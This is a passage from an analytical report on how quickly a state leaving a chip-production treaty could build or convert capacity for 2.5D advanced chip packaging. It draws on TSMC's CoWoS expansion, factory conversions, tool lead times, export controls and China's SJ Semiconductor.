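The gap for 2026 probably arises because the lower figure is an average for the year and the higher one is a year-end rate. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 at the end of 2025 to 140,000 at the end of 2026, it averages 105,000 over the year, which is close to the lower figure. Averaging does not explain the gap for 2027, because capacity would have to rise from 130,000 to 324,000 during the year to average 227,000, and even the optimistic forecasts go no higher than 260,000.

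The 227,000 figure makes more sense as a year-end rate, because steady growth from 130,000 to 227,000 would average about 178,000, close to the demand DIGITIMES expects. Tom's Hardware's two figures may therefore combine an average for 2026 with a year-end rate for 2027, which would overstate the growth, though nobody has confirmed this. Published figures for 2026 range from 106,000 to 140,000, and the year-end rate is probably near the top of that range. Those for the end of 2027 range from 200,000 to 260,000.

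If capacity grows from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, it will double in 24 months, compared with 14 months at TSMC's 2022–2027 rate. Growth would slow only in percentage terms, because TSMC added about 35,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2025 and about 60,000 in 2026, and under this forecast its annual additions would average 65,000 in 2027 and 2028.

### Plans and outcomes

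TSMC has raised its CoWoS plans repeatedly. In 2023 it planned to more than double capacity by the end of 2024. In May 2024 it announced a target of increasing capacity by over 60 percent a year until at least 2026 (Shilov 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). That would bring capacity to more than four times its 2023 level (1.6³ ≈ 4.1).

At TSMC's target growth rate of 60 percent a year, capacity would rise from 35,000 wafers a month in 2024 to about 90,000 in 2026. In December 2024 TrendForce relayed a forecast of 90,000 for the end of 2026, so investors seem to have expected TSMC to meet its target but not beat it. The later estimate of 130,000 is about 45 percent higher and implies growth of 93 percent a year over the two years. Much of the increase in the forecasts came late. Equipment makers cited by DIGITIMES said the plan for the end of 2026 was at one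 point 110,000. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reported in March that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000.

Forecasts made only a year ahead were more accurate. Those from autumn 2024 put 2025 capacity at 65,000 to 80,000, and the equipment makers later gave 70,000. Machine orders probably explain why the shorter forecasts were better. TechPowerUp reported that by October 2024 suppliers had almost no delivery slots left for 2025, and TSMC had already placed orders for 2026. Anyone who knew of those orders could estimate 2025 capacity fairly well, but TSMC still had time to add to its 2026 orders.

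If the December 2024 forecast reflected TSMC's plans at the time, later decisions by the company and its suppliers produced 40,000 wafers a month of extra capacity within two years. That gives a rough upper limit on how long an experienced manufacturer needs to respond to new demand. The limit is rough because TSMC may have got some of the extra output by running existing machines harder, and the figure for the end of 2026 is itself a forecast.

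### A new plant at Chiayi

The history of a single site better shows how long a new plant takes to begin production. TSMC began building a packaging campus, AP7, at Chiayi in southern Taiwan in May 2024. By mid-December, TrendForce reported, the steel frame was taking shape. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, from June 2026, lists AP7 among 11 packaging facilities that TSMC operates in Taiwan. TSMC therefore probably installed tools and began production there in the 18 months between those two reports, and the site took at most about 25 months to go from groundbreaking to operation.

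That figure needs care because AP7 has several buildings and TSMC was still expanding the campus in 2026. An operating plant may also be far from full output. Tom's Hardware reports that the campus will mainly serve customers of SoIC, TSMC's process for stacking chips directly on top of each other. SoIC needs different bonding machines from CoWoS, so the Chiayi campus is better evidence of how fast TSMC can construct buildings than of how fast it can add CoWoS lines.

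On 3 December 2024, TSMC's AP6B plant at Zhunan in northern Taiwan received its occupancy permit, the official permission to use a finished building. TSMC still had to complete and qualify the production line before it could ship in volume.

TSMC's logic fabs give some idea of how long that stage can take. At its October 2026 earnings call, covered in NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, chairman C.C. Wei said that workers were installing machines in the second Arizona fab and volume production would start in the third quarter of 2027. That is about a year from the first machines to volume output. A modern logic process has about 5,000 steps, many more than CoWoS, so a packaging line should take less time if the engineers know the process.

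Wei also announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. If TSMC meets that date with a logic fab, it could probably build a packaging plant at least as fast. But the date is only a plan, and TSMC already has contractors, suppliers and other plants nearby.

### Construction and tools

TSMC's builders are already working about as fast as they can. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (July 2026) cited suppliers who said that nearly all of the company's new sites had crews working in shifts around the clock. TSMC is also building more plants at once. Tom's Hardware reports that it built or converted nine factory phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. Building in parallel adds more capacity each year but doesn't shorten the time each building takes.

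Tools took longer to arrive as the expansion went on. According to IT之家, the wait between order and delivery had grown to six to eight months by October 2026, up from three to six months. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) had reported a wait of at least seven to nine months in July. The two ranges overlap and may cover different machines, so they don't show that deliveries sped up between July and October.

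TSMC caused some of the delay itself. In July 2026 it had still not decided how to divide its 2027 equipment orders among suppliers, who feared both a price war and late deliveries. A machine ordered then would have shipped between February and April 2027, and TSMC would still have had to install and qualify it. Since packaging takes about eight weeks, the machine's first volume output could hardly have come before the middle of the year.

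The longer tool lead times of 2026 slow down extra lines in existing buildings more than they slow down new plants. If a new plant takes 15 months to build, a company can order machines at the start and have them arrive before the clean room is ready, so a nine-month wait adds no delay. A company adding a line to a finished clean room has to wait the full nine months.

Tom's Hardware reports that by October 2026 TSMC had placed the year's equipment orders at existing prices to get the machines on time, instead of bargaining for discounts or extra features as it usually does. TrendForce found that CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023 and that the shortage has spread to related equipment, according to SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026).

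### Process changes and staff

A packaging line with the same machines can produce less when it switches to new products. Fewer units fit on each wafer when packages are larger, and each package takes longer to test. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell processor needs three to four times as much testing time as a Hopper, and that the next generation, Rubin, may need up to seven times as much as a Hopper. A tester that could handle 700 Hoppers in a given period would get through about 175 to 230 Blackwells, or perhaps as few as 100 Rubins. The plant has to buy more testers or leave finished packages waiting to be tested.

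TSMC announced in 2026 that it had cut the time from development to volume production for CoWoS by 30 percent compared with earlier generations. It also reported that using AI to compare and adjust large numbers of machine settings had cut the time needed to validate new tools by more than 20 percent. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the starting duration for either figure, so neither can be converted into months.

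Most of the evidence about staff is indirect. TSMC's advantage comes less from how many people it can hire than from how many already know the work. The company uses the same recipes, machine settings and measurements across its large fabs, so engineers who fix a problem at one site can apply the solution at the others. TSMC says technology transfer was 20 percent faster for its 2-nanometre process than for its 3-nanometre one, and credits a related programme that brings researchers and factory engineers together early. Both are logic processes, but an experienced packaging team would have the same kind of advantage when it opened a second line.

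### Caution about demand

In the first years of the AI boom, TSMC's judgement of demand probably limited CoWoS expansion as much as any physical obstacle did. The company had little reason to build ahead of orders and risk an expensive idle plant. According to TechPowerUp, advanced packaging still earned a slightly lower gross margin in October 2024 than TSMC's business as a whole, and the industry had originally expected the expansion to slow down. TSMC raised its plans as orders arrived, several times in 2024 alone.

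Packaging has since become more profitable. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) puts the average price of a CoWoS wafer at around $10,000, about the same as a 7-nanometre logic wafer, and packaging requires relatively little capital spending. Even so, TSMC's forecasts kept falling short. Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer, said that by July 2026 the company's expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times the original estimate. His figure covers all of TSMC's production, not just packaging.

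TSMC continued to check whether demand was real. Wei told investors in October 2026 that it had sent teams to the United States to see how far the cloud companies had got with their data centres and whether they had enough power. The teams came back reassured. At the same event he said that CoWoS was still in short supply despite large additions every year. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported that he had called capacity "extremely tight" in July.

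The outcome for 2026 suggests that TSMC had not been building as fast as possible. It beat the December 2024 forecast by 45 percent, which it could hardly have done if that forecast had been the physical limit. The shortage doesn't prove otherwise, since a cautious company in a growing market would also run short. By late 2026, TSMC was building through the night and giving up its usual discounts to get machines sooner, so it was no longer waiting mainly for evidence of demand. Investors cited by TrendForce in June expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20 percent to about 10 percent by the end of the year.

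### What a state in a hurry could copy

The government of a withdrawing state would not need to wait for customers. It could order machines on the first day, pay for lines that might stand idle and start more plants than it expected to need. It could also keep to one small package design, which would avoid most of the process changes and longer tests that come with each new Nvidia generation. These choices would save time compared with TSMC's expansion, especially before 2025.

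Urgency would help much less with construction, because TSMC's crews already work around the clock. If the state had no suitable building, Chiayi's limit of about 25 months would be a reasonable starting point, though a less experienced builder could take longer. TSMC saved some construction work by converting a display factory it bought from Innolux.

Waits for tools could be longer or shorter after a withdrawal than in 2026, when a boom caused long delays. Under a treaty that capped chip production, suppliers might have machines to spare, or they might have closed production lines for lack of orders. They would also have to be willing and allowed to sell to the withdrawing state. A state under embargo might get no machines, whereas TSMC can expect early deliveries as one of the suppliers' largest customers.

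Experience is TSMC's hardest advantage to reproduce. By 2022, TSMC had produced CoWoS in volume for ten years, and its engineers could copy a working line. A state without such a line would have to develop the process while it built the plant.

TSMC's doubling time of 14 months can't be used to predict how fast a state leaving the treaty would expand. A state that starts from zero has nothing to double, and one that starts with a small line could grow much faster in percentage terms. DIGITIMES expects combined demand for CoWoS-like packaging at ASE and Amkor to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level, because both companies are starting from a low base. The quantities a state might want are also small by TSMC's standards. Packaging 1.2 million H100s in a year takes about 3,400 wafers a month, while TSMC increased its monthly capacity by about 5,000 wafers every month in 2026.

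The startup delay is therefore more relevant than the growth rate. Suppose a state has an empty clean room, enough interposers, and suppliers willing to sell it machines. At 2026 lead times, the machines arrive after six to nine months. Qualification then takes about four months, and the first volume packages come out two months after that. The total is 12 to 15 months, or 9 to 12 at the shorter lead times before the shortage. Neither range includes the time to install the machines or repeat a failed test.

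## What would it take to convert existing factories to 2.5D packaging?

The estimate of 12 to 15 months assumes that the state already has an empty clean room. Few states do, but many have factories with clean rooms in use. Older chip fabs could make interposers, OSAT plants could attach chips to them, and display factories offer large clean buildings with plenty of power. Converting any of these avoids some construction. The remaining delay depends on how many of the existing machines can be reused and, under an embargo, on whether anyone will supply the others.

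### Older chip fabs

A fab that makes 65-nanometre chips on 300 mm wafers can keep most of its lithography, deposition, copper plating and polishing tools, along with its supplies of ultrapure water and gases. The machines that form transistors, such as ion implanters, would go unused. An older fab that wires its chips with aluminium would have to buy equipment for copper wiring.

An existing factory's biggest gap is in equipment for making through-silicon vias. Ordinary chip etchers cut only shallow features, so the factory has to install deep reactive-ion etchers. It also needs plating baths that fill deep holes from the bottom up, and equipment for making microbumps. If it thins its own interposers, it must also add grinders and machines that attach temporary support wafers.

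Engineers can qualify part of this work quickly. They can detect a broken via by running current through a test pattern of thousands of vias in a row, which requires no processors or memory, and they can check the stitched seams with similar patterns. But they need finished packages to learn whether the interposer survives soldering, moulding and thinning, so the last stage of qualification still takes months.

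Wafer size limits which fabs are useful. On the same assumptions as the earlier table, a 200 mm wafer fits about 11 Hopper-size interposers, compared with about 30 on a 300 mm wafer, and a packaging line set up for 300 mm wafers could not process the smaller ones without changes. TSMC is winding down much of its 200 mm production. According to United Daily News's *台積電調產能…淡出成熟製程 將多數8吋代工釋出給世界先進*, the company has twice sold 200 mm tools to its affiliate Vanguard and wants the space and staff for AI work.

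The conversion of this type with the clearest dates is in Malta, New York. On 8 October 2026, the American contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries (2026) announced that it would add capacity at its fab there to make silicon interposers for TSMC. It expects volume production to start ramping up in the first half of 2028, 15 to 21 months after the announcement. CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC* puts the value of the five-year agreement at $2 billion.

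Some of the preparation may have come before the 15 to 21 months, since GlobalFoundries (2025) had announced plans in January 2025 for an advanced packaging and photonics centre at its New York factory. A fab with no packaging plans could therefore need longer. But the 15 to 21 months could also overstate the time needed, because a commercial supplier has no reason to start before its customer wants the parts.

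According to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*, GlobalFoundries must align its design rules, manufacturing process and qualification procedures with TSMC's. It will make several interposer designs, because each suits one particular processor. Some interposers contain deep trench capacitors, tiny charge stores etched into the silicon that steady the processor's power supply. Large interposers need stitching, and Tom's Hardware considers it an open question whether GlobalFoundries can do this. A withdrawing state that needs only one small design could avoid much of this work, but it would not have help from TSMC's engineers.

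The companies haven't disclosed the planned capacity, but the price allows a rough guess. Over five years, $2 billion comes to about $33 million a month. A bare interposer wafer should cost less than the roughly $10,000 TSMC charges on average for a complete CoWoS wafer. If the money pays only for interposers, it would buy at least 3,300 wafers a month, almost enough to package 1.2 million H100s a year. The contract doesn't cover attaching chips to the interposers, mounting them on substrates or testing the packages.

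Interposers also have to compete with other products for old fabs. PSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that makes interposers, finished selling its Tongluo fab to the American memory maker Micron in March 2026. Focus Taiwan's *PSMC, Micron to begin tech collaboration as sale of Miaoli plant completed* (2026) reports that Micron will install memory production lines in the existing clean rooms and expects meaningful shipments from its 2028 fiscal year, which begins around September 2027. Even an experienced company with a finished 300 mm fab thus expects to need about 18 months to switch it to a different product. A government in a hurry would also have to choose between using a fab for interposers and using it for memory, since HBM may be as scarce as packaging.

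Conversion is easier when the old and new processes share their tools. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre chips at modest cost, because the newer process uses 85 to 90 percent of the same tools. An old fab that switched to making interposers would keep a smaller share of its tools.

### OSAT plants

OSAT plants already do much of the work that comes after the interposer is made. Bumping lines plate solder contacts onto wafers. Fan-out lines embed a chip in resin and extend its wiring past its edges to make more room for contacts. A plant with both can keep most of its assembly machines and the staff who run them. It might also make polymer interposers, like those in CoWoS-R, instead of buying silicon ones.

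Most of the missing equipment is for precise work or large packages. The plant needs bonders that can place a large die within a few micrometres, ovens and carriers that keep big modules flat, and dispensers that can push underfill through a narrow gap. It also needs X-ray machines to find bad joints, and testers that can power and cool a 700-watt processor. Engineers would normally practise with dummy chips before risking working dies and memory. Then they would have to qualify the whole package, because an oven setting that works for a phone processor may warp a module several times as large.

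OSATs have handled part of TSMC's CoWoS work for years. In September 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC's Newly Acquired AP8 Facility in Southern Taiwan Rumored to Start Production* (2024) relayed analysts' forecasts that TSMC's own capacity would exceed 32,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, and that outsourcing would bring the total close to 40,000. Other companies would supply nearly 8,000 of those, or about a fifth. DIGITIMES' later forecast of demand at ASE and Amkor implies growth from about 7,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 39,000 in 2027. If those firms can meet that demand, they will add about as much capacity in a year as TSMC itself was forecast to have at the end of 2024.

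Neither forecast dates the conversion of a particular OSAT line. Under a newer ten-year agreement, announced in June 2026, TSMC will buy advanced packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*, which relays reporting by The Register, gives 2028 as the expected opening date for the Amkor site. Amkor is building a new campus there, so the date reflects construction time more than how fast an OSAT could convert an existing line. An OSAT that already has suitable bonders and a supply of interposers might need only the six months or so for qualification and the first production cycle, but no dated case confirms this.

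### Display factories and AP8

Display tools process sheets of glass more than a metre across, so a packaging company that buys a display factory has to replace nearly all the production equipment. It keeps the building, the clean room, the power supply, the water and air systems, and perhaps some of the staff. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Two AUO Fabs Worth TWD 30B+* (2026) attributes the demand for older display factories to their large clean rooms and ample power. TweakTown's *TSMC, Micron, ASE seek deals to convert old display plants* reports that the three companies are competing for them.

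TSMC's AP8 plant in Tainan, which makes CoWoS packages, is the most useful example because it used to be an ordinary display factory. Evertiq's *TSMC acquires Innolux's 5.5G factory in Tainan* reports that Innolux closed its display line there at the end of 2023. On 15 August 2024, TSMC announced that it was buying the plant for NT$17.14 billion. TSMC's regulatory filing gives a floor area of 317,444 square metres. TrendForce's *TSMC Acquires Innolux's Plant in Southern Taiwan to Expand Advanced Packaging Capacity* (2024) gives just over 96,000 square metres, probably a unit error, since 317,444 square metres is about 96,000 ping, the unit used in Taiwanese property deals.

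TSMC bought the building mainly to avoid a lengthy environmental assessment, according to supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce. The plant needed only internal modifications, and suppliers were already working on the equipment a month after the sale. TSMC planned for deliveries to start in April 2025, trial production to take about another quarter, and output to begin in the second half of the year.

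The tools seem to have arrived on time. In March 2025, TrendForce reported that installation could start in April, and TVBS News' *Taiwan chip giant expands CoWoS capacity with AP8 facility* (2025) covered an opening ceremony on 2 April. The ceremony probably marked the arrival of tools, since production was still months away. TVBS News names CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R as the plant's products. TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant* reports that 2,000 machines were planned, with installation due to finish by the end of 2025.

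The date of first output is less certain. In December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan, Projected to Nearly Triple* (2024) forecast small-scale production by the end of 2025, towards the late end of the earlier plan. Tom's Hardware listed AP8 among TSMC's operating plants in June 2026. If the forecast was right, the conversion took about 16 months from purchase to first output. Going by the June 2026 listing, it took at most 22 months.

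Reaching high-volume production took longer. TrendForce's December 2024 report estimated that the factory floor could support 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, but expected TSMC to use some of it for other kinds of packaging. TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026) reported that by January 2026 TSMC had decided to add a second plant at AP8 and use both for CoWoS. Tom's Hardware reports an expected capacity of more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, 26 to 28 months after the purchase.

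A state that wanted 1.2 million H100s a year would need 3,400 wafers a month. If AP8's capacity rose steadily from zero at the end of 2025 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, it would have passed 3,400 within about a month. The ramp would therefore add little time for a state with engineers as experienced as TSMC's. A state without them might wait much longer for acceptable yields, and AP8's ramp can't be used to estimate how long.

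Converting the display factory into AP8 got TSMC to tool installation roughly 7 to 11 months sooner than building AP7, its new campus at Chiayi. Tools arrived at AP8 about eight months after the purchase, compared with 15 to 19 months after construction of AP7 began in May 2024. The range for AP7 reflects two TrendForce reports. In March 2025, TrendForce reported that TSMC had moved tool installation forward to August, but in December it reported that the more advanced of the two phases had only recently begun to install and test equipment. Archaeological remains had delayed the other phase, where TSMC did not expect volume production until 2027. Conversion saved no time after installation began, because a converted plant still has to install and qualify every machine.

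A newer purchase has a much slower timetable. On 29 October 2026, TSMC agreed to buy two display factories in Taichung from AUO, another Taiwanese display maker. UDN's *台積電砸388億元買友達中科廠 取得近13萬坪廠房* gives a price of NT$38.8 billion for about 429,000 square metres, including clean rooms and their supporting equipment. That is about NT$90,000 per square metre, compared with about NT$54,000 for Innolux's factory. The properties differ, but a two-thirds increase in two years is consistent with usable clean rooms having become scarcer.

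AUO was still making displays in both factories. According to UDN's *台積電、友達合攻先進封裝 在玻璃基板 CoPoS 領域合作開發新製程*, employees expected one to stop production in April 2027 and the other in September, because customers first had to qualify AUO's production lines at other sites. AUO said it had no timetable. Xintec, a packaging firm partly owned by TSMC, will install and run a line for the later packaging steps under a seven-year agreement. UDN expects volume production from the first phase in 2029, 26 to 38 months after the sale. TSMC reportedly hopes to keep about a third of the AUO workers, who already know how to run a clean room.

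The 2029 date may allow time for more than the conversion. TSMC and AUO also plan to develop packaging on glass panels at the site, and TrendForce reported in August 2026 that TSMC did not expect volume production with panels before late 2028 or 2029. Xintec also has to raise money. A government could pay immediately, order its equivalent of AUO to stop production, and install a proven process, so it could probably convert a factory much faster than the AUO timetable suggests.

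| Site | Starting point | Purchase, agreement or start of work | First output or ramp | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP8, Tainan | idle display factory | August 2024 | planned for second half of 2025, operating by June 2026 | 11–22 |
| AP7, Chiayi | new construction | May 2024 | planned for 2026, operating by June 2026 | 20–25 |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta | working chip fab | October 2026 | planned for first half of 2028 | 15–21 |
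| Micron, Tongluo (memory) | finished chip fab | March 2026 | planned for fiscal 2028 | 18 or more |
| AUO factories, Taichung | working display factories | October 2026 | planned for 2029 | 26–38 |

Only the two TSMC plants in the table have begun production, so most of these intervals are planned times. The intervals also start from different events. Innolux's factory had been idle for more than seven months when TSMC bought it, and its interval does not include that time.

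TSMC's plans suggest that government urgency could speed up construction. In 2024, TrendForce cited Jun He, a TSMC vice president for advanced packaging, as saying that the company would cut construction time from the typical three to five years to less than two. A withdrawing state could also waive the environmental assessment that TSMC avoided by buying AP8. If it did, it would gain less than TSMC did from using an existing building.

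### Where the machines come from

All the companies in these examples could buy tools from foreign suppliers, though waits reached eight or nine months in 2026. A state under embargo might have to use local, old or stockpiled tools.

The number of machines is small enough to make a stockpile plausible. AP8 is planned to have 2,000 machines and has a floor capacity of 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, which is 40 to 50 machines for every 1,000 wafers a month, so a line for 3,400 wafers a month would need about 140 to 170. This estimate is rough because the 2,000 machines may include testers and tools for other products, and because CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R do not need the same equipment as a full silicon interposer. A much smaller line would need more machines per wafer because it must have at least one of every type.

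With 30 packages on a wafer and seven pieces in each package, 3,400 wafers a month require 714,000 placements. If a bonder places 500 pieces an hour and runs for 500 hours a month, three bonders can do this work, and the state would need others to mount the finished modules on substrates. These speeds are assumptions, and slower, more careful placement would raise the number. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the state would need only about 30 bonders for placement.

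The next table lists major suppliers for each step. The names and the judgements about Chinese tools come from general industry knowledge, not from a market survey. Even if a Chinese company sells a machine to many packaging plants, outsiders may not know whether it works well on large packages with HBM.

| Step | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese alternative | Evidence of volume use |
|---|---|---|---|
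| Bonding | Besi (Netherlands), ASMPT (Singapore), Hanmi (South Korea) | Capcon and other small makers | Weak for large HBM packages |
| Grinding | Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Hwatsing | Commercial 300 mm machines, but performance on thin interposers is uncertain |
| TSV etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (United States), SPTS (United Kingdom) | AMEC, Naura | Strongest of the six, with etchers in commercial use |
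| Plating | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Ebara (Japan) | ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary | Commercial sales to packaging plants, but yields are not public |
| Lithography | Canon and Nikon (Japan), Veeco (United States) | SMEE | First 2.5D packaging machine delivered in 2022, but output is uncertain |
| Inspection | KLA and Onto Innovation (United States), Camtek (Israel) | Skyverse | Commercial sales, but ability to find faults in dense packages is uncertain |

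China, unlike most other states, has some alternative for every step in the table, so an embargo would be more likely to slow its packaging than to stop it. Bonding and inspection look hardest to replace, because small errors there ruin expensive chips and a plant may not discover them for two months. Etching looks easiest to replace. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis study of Chinese chipmaking, predicted that the Shanghai toolmaker AMEC would take over much of the Chinese market for dielectric and copper etching whatever foreign governments did. That is good evidence of AMEC's skill, although etching deep holes in silicon differs from cutting thin insulating layers.

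However, according to the same study, Chinese fabs were still importing large numbers of even the easier tools in 2024, which suggests that local versions were worse, scarcer or slower to qualify. Patel and colleagues write that engineers close this gap by running the same experiments on a Chinese machine and its foreign equivalent side by side, then using the foreign machine's results to calibrate the Chinese one. A state that did this before withdrawal could replace the foreign machine much faster than one that first tried local tools after an embargo began.

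Replacing several tools at once also makes failures harder to trace. If a package fails after a plant has changed its bonder, underfill dispenser and reflow oven, engineers may need several more batches to find the cause. Suppose each of the three tools needs two rounds of adjustment, and each round takes the full eight-week cycle. The work takes about four months if engineers can adjust all three tools together, and nearly a year if they must adjust them one at a time. TSMC considers this kind of testing important enough to build a site for it. The Tribune's *TSMC plans Kaohsiung site expansion to boost semiconductor testing efficiency* describes plans for small clean rooms, laboratories and a training centre in Kaohsiung, which the company expects will help it validate materials and equipment 25 to 50 percent more efficiently.

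Asia Times is more confident about China's position, arguing that the country's large market presence and sophisticated technology make its packaging industry relatively immune to American restrictions. China's size and experience help with the OSAT steps and make it easier to find staff, but they don't show that its plants could keep making large 2.5D packages if they lost their Japanese grinders or Dutch bonders.

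### Underfill and moulding compounds

Japanese companies are prominent suppliers of the resins used in packaging. Namics and Resonac make underfill, as does Henkel of Germany, while Sumitomo Bakelite and Resonac make moulding compounds. Chinese alternatives include underfill from Darbond and moulding compounds from Huahai Chengke. Commercial sales of these Chinese products are weak evidence that they would work in CoWoS-class packages, because a resin that protects a small chip may crack or pull away from a large one.

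2.5D packaging uses very little underfill. A Hopper-size package has about 1,540 square millimetres of chips on its interposer. If the gap beneath them is 50 micrometres high, it holds 77 cubic millimetres of underfill, so 1.2 million packages need about 90 litres. Waste and the second underfill, between the interposer and the substrate, would multiply this several times, but the total would still fit in a few drums.

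Such small shipments would be hard to stop with an embargo. But the resin would be hard to stockpile, because many underfills keep for only six months to a year, even in a freezer. A state could therefore buy enough resin for its first packages before it withdrew, but a programme lasting several years would need a continuing source or a local substitute. Changing the resin would mean repeating the reliability tests, including the nine-week heat test.

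### What current export controls cover

American controls on China are the closest existing parallel to an embargo by treaty members. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes them as of September 2025. In 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added China-wide controls on advanced packaging equipment and HBM. It also added controls on "node-agnostic" tools, which can make both old and advanced chips, and widened the rule that lets it restrict foreign products made with American technology.

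These categories do not cover everything in a packaging plant. Other chipmaking equipment falls under rules that depend on the buyer and the intended use, and whether a particular etcher or bonder needs a licence also depends on its technical specifications. Saws, moulding presses and standard grinders are the most likely to be left out of controls by type, because so many ordinary factories use them. The controls probably also leave out some suitable lithography machines. The American rules target deep-ultraviolet machines that can print very fine patterns, but an interposer with 0.8-micrometre lines can be made on older machines that use longer wavelengths.

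Limits on named buyers are easier to avoid than limits on a whole country. The Congressional Research Service notes that Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's efforts to make HBM, was still not on the list of restricted companies in September 2025 and could buy American equipment. Patel and colleagues describe a restricted fab of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, that is joined to an unrestricted one by an overhead track that carries wafers between them, so a tool in the unrestricted fab can serve both. They conclude that officials should assume they cannot control how a machine is used once it enters the country.

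American export controls also depend on allies, because many key packaging tools come from Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Japan and the Netherlands had broadly matched the American country-wide restrictions but not those on particular buyers and uses. BIS extended its controls to more foreign-made tools later that year. An embargo after a treaty withdrawal could be stricter than these controls, because the other members would have a shared reason to join and no need to distinguish between civilian and military buyers.

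### Stockpiles, old tools and service

A state that expected an embargo could buy its machines early. The Congressional Research Service says Chinese firms may be able to stockpile tools because new American controls take time to write and licences issued afterwards sometimes let sales continue. Patel and colleagues estimate that factories linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, compared with almost nothing in 2022. They add that a buyer can have a tool delivered to a warehouse and move it later. A state with 140 to 170 machines in storage would not have to wait for deliveries.

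Used machines are another source. Older 300 mm fabs have lithography, deposition, plating and polishing tools that can make interposers, and OSAT plants have grinders and moulding presses. A government could take these from factories that make phone or car chips, but those factories would then produce less. The 200 mm tools that TSMC has sold are much less useful for a 300 mm line. Any tool moved to a new site also needs recalibration, and a line built from several factories' machines would be harder to tune than one with matching equipment.

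Machines need spare parts and people who can repair them. American rules already forbid US citizens and residents to service restricted equipment in China. Patel and colleagues argue that if the United States stopped all sales and service of tools with any American content, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, and might not work at all. Packaging uses simpler machines and far fewer steps than chip fabrication, so a packaging line would probably last longer, particularly if its owner had stored pumps, seals, bonding heads and grinding wheels.

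Even six months would be enough for a small programme if the line were already qualified, since a line processing 100 wafers a month can package the 12,000 H100s in the earlier example in four to five months. At 3,400 wafers a month, a line would make about 600,000 packages in six months, half of the larger programme's annual target of 1.2 million. Engineers might also keep old lines running longer by repairing machines with parts from broken ones, though output would fall with each machine lost.

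A stockpile of uninstalled machines is less useful. Qualification and the first production cycle take about six months after installation, so the machines would have half a year of wear before they produced anything useful. The state would also have to install them without the suppliers' engineers, who normally set up and calibrate new equipment. It would need spare parts for the first year more than extra machines, and it would need to have trained its own technicians before the suppliers left.

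## How much 2.5D packaging can China and the United States do at home?

A state that leaves the treaty with a qualified packaging line can use it immediately. China has at least one company that packages chips on silicon interposers in volume. Its output is probably a few thousand wafers a month, while most estimates put TSMC's at about 130,000 by the end of 2026. The United States has Intel, whose process differs from TSMC's CoWoS, and will have little other capacity before 2028.

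Chinese packaging figures are easy to misread because press reports often mix plans with production. Announced investment is a plan that a company may carry out over many years or abandon. Installed capacity means the machines are in the clean room. Qualified output means customers have tested and accepted packages from those machines. Most of the large sums that Chinese firms published in 2026 are announced investment.

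### SJ Semiconductor

The best evidence of qualified output in China comes from SJ Semiconductor, a company in Jiangyin, Jiangsu province, that SMIC and the packaging firm JCET set up as a joint venture in 2014. In a press release carried by MCADCafe, *SJSemi closed $700M new financing to further boost its Advanced Packaging projects*, the company said that as of 2024 it was the only one in mainland China able to mass-produce silicon-based 2.5D packages. In its report for the first half of 2026, *2026 年半年度报告*, it claims only to be one of the earliest and largest producers. Other Chinese firms may have started production in the meantime, or the company may have become more careful about its claims after listing in Shanghai in April 2026.

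The half-year report lists several processes under the brand name SmartPoser and gives the stage of development of each. Three of them correspond to TSMC's versions of CoWoS.

| SJ Semiconductor's process | TSMC counterpart | Stated limits | Stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer | CoWoS-S | about 3 reticles, more than 10 chips | large-scale production |
| Polymer interposer | CoWoS-R | 2-micrometre lines, 6 metal layers, more than 4 chips | small-scale trial production |
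| Silicon bridges in a moulded interposer | CoWoS-L | 6 reticles | full process verified, no volume production |

A Hopper-size interposer covers about 1.9 reticles, so SJ Semiconductor's silicon process is large enough for a package like the H100's. The process may not be fully mature at that size, however. A company research project to prepare it for volume output at up to two reticles is now in trial production. Much of the current production may therefore use smaller interposers, or yields near two reticles may still need to improve.

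SJ Semiconductor also reports that it can stitch several masks together without misalignment, and it has a separate project to develop silicon interposers. It therefore probably makes at least some of its own interposers, whereas ASE and Amkor have relied on foundries for theirs. If so, after a withdrawal it could do CoWoS-S work by itself, from the bare silicon wafer to the finished package. Its engineers are also building test equipment for packages that draw 500 and 1,200 watts, a range that includes the 700-watt H100.

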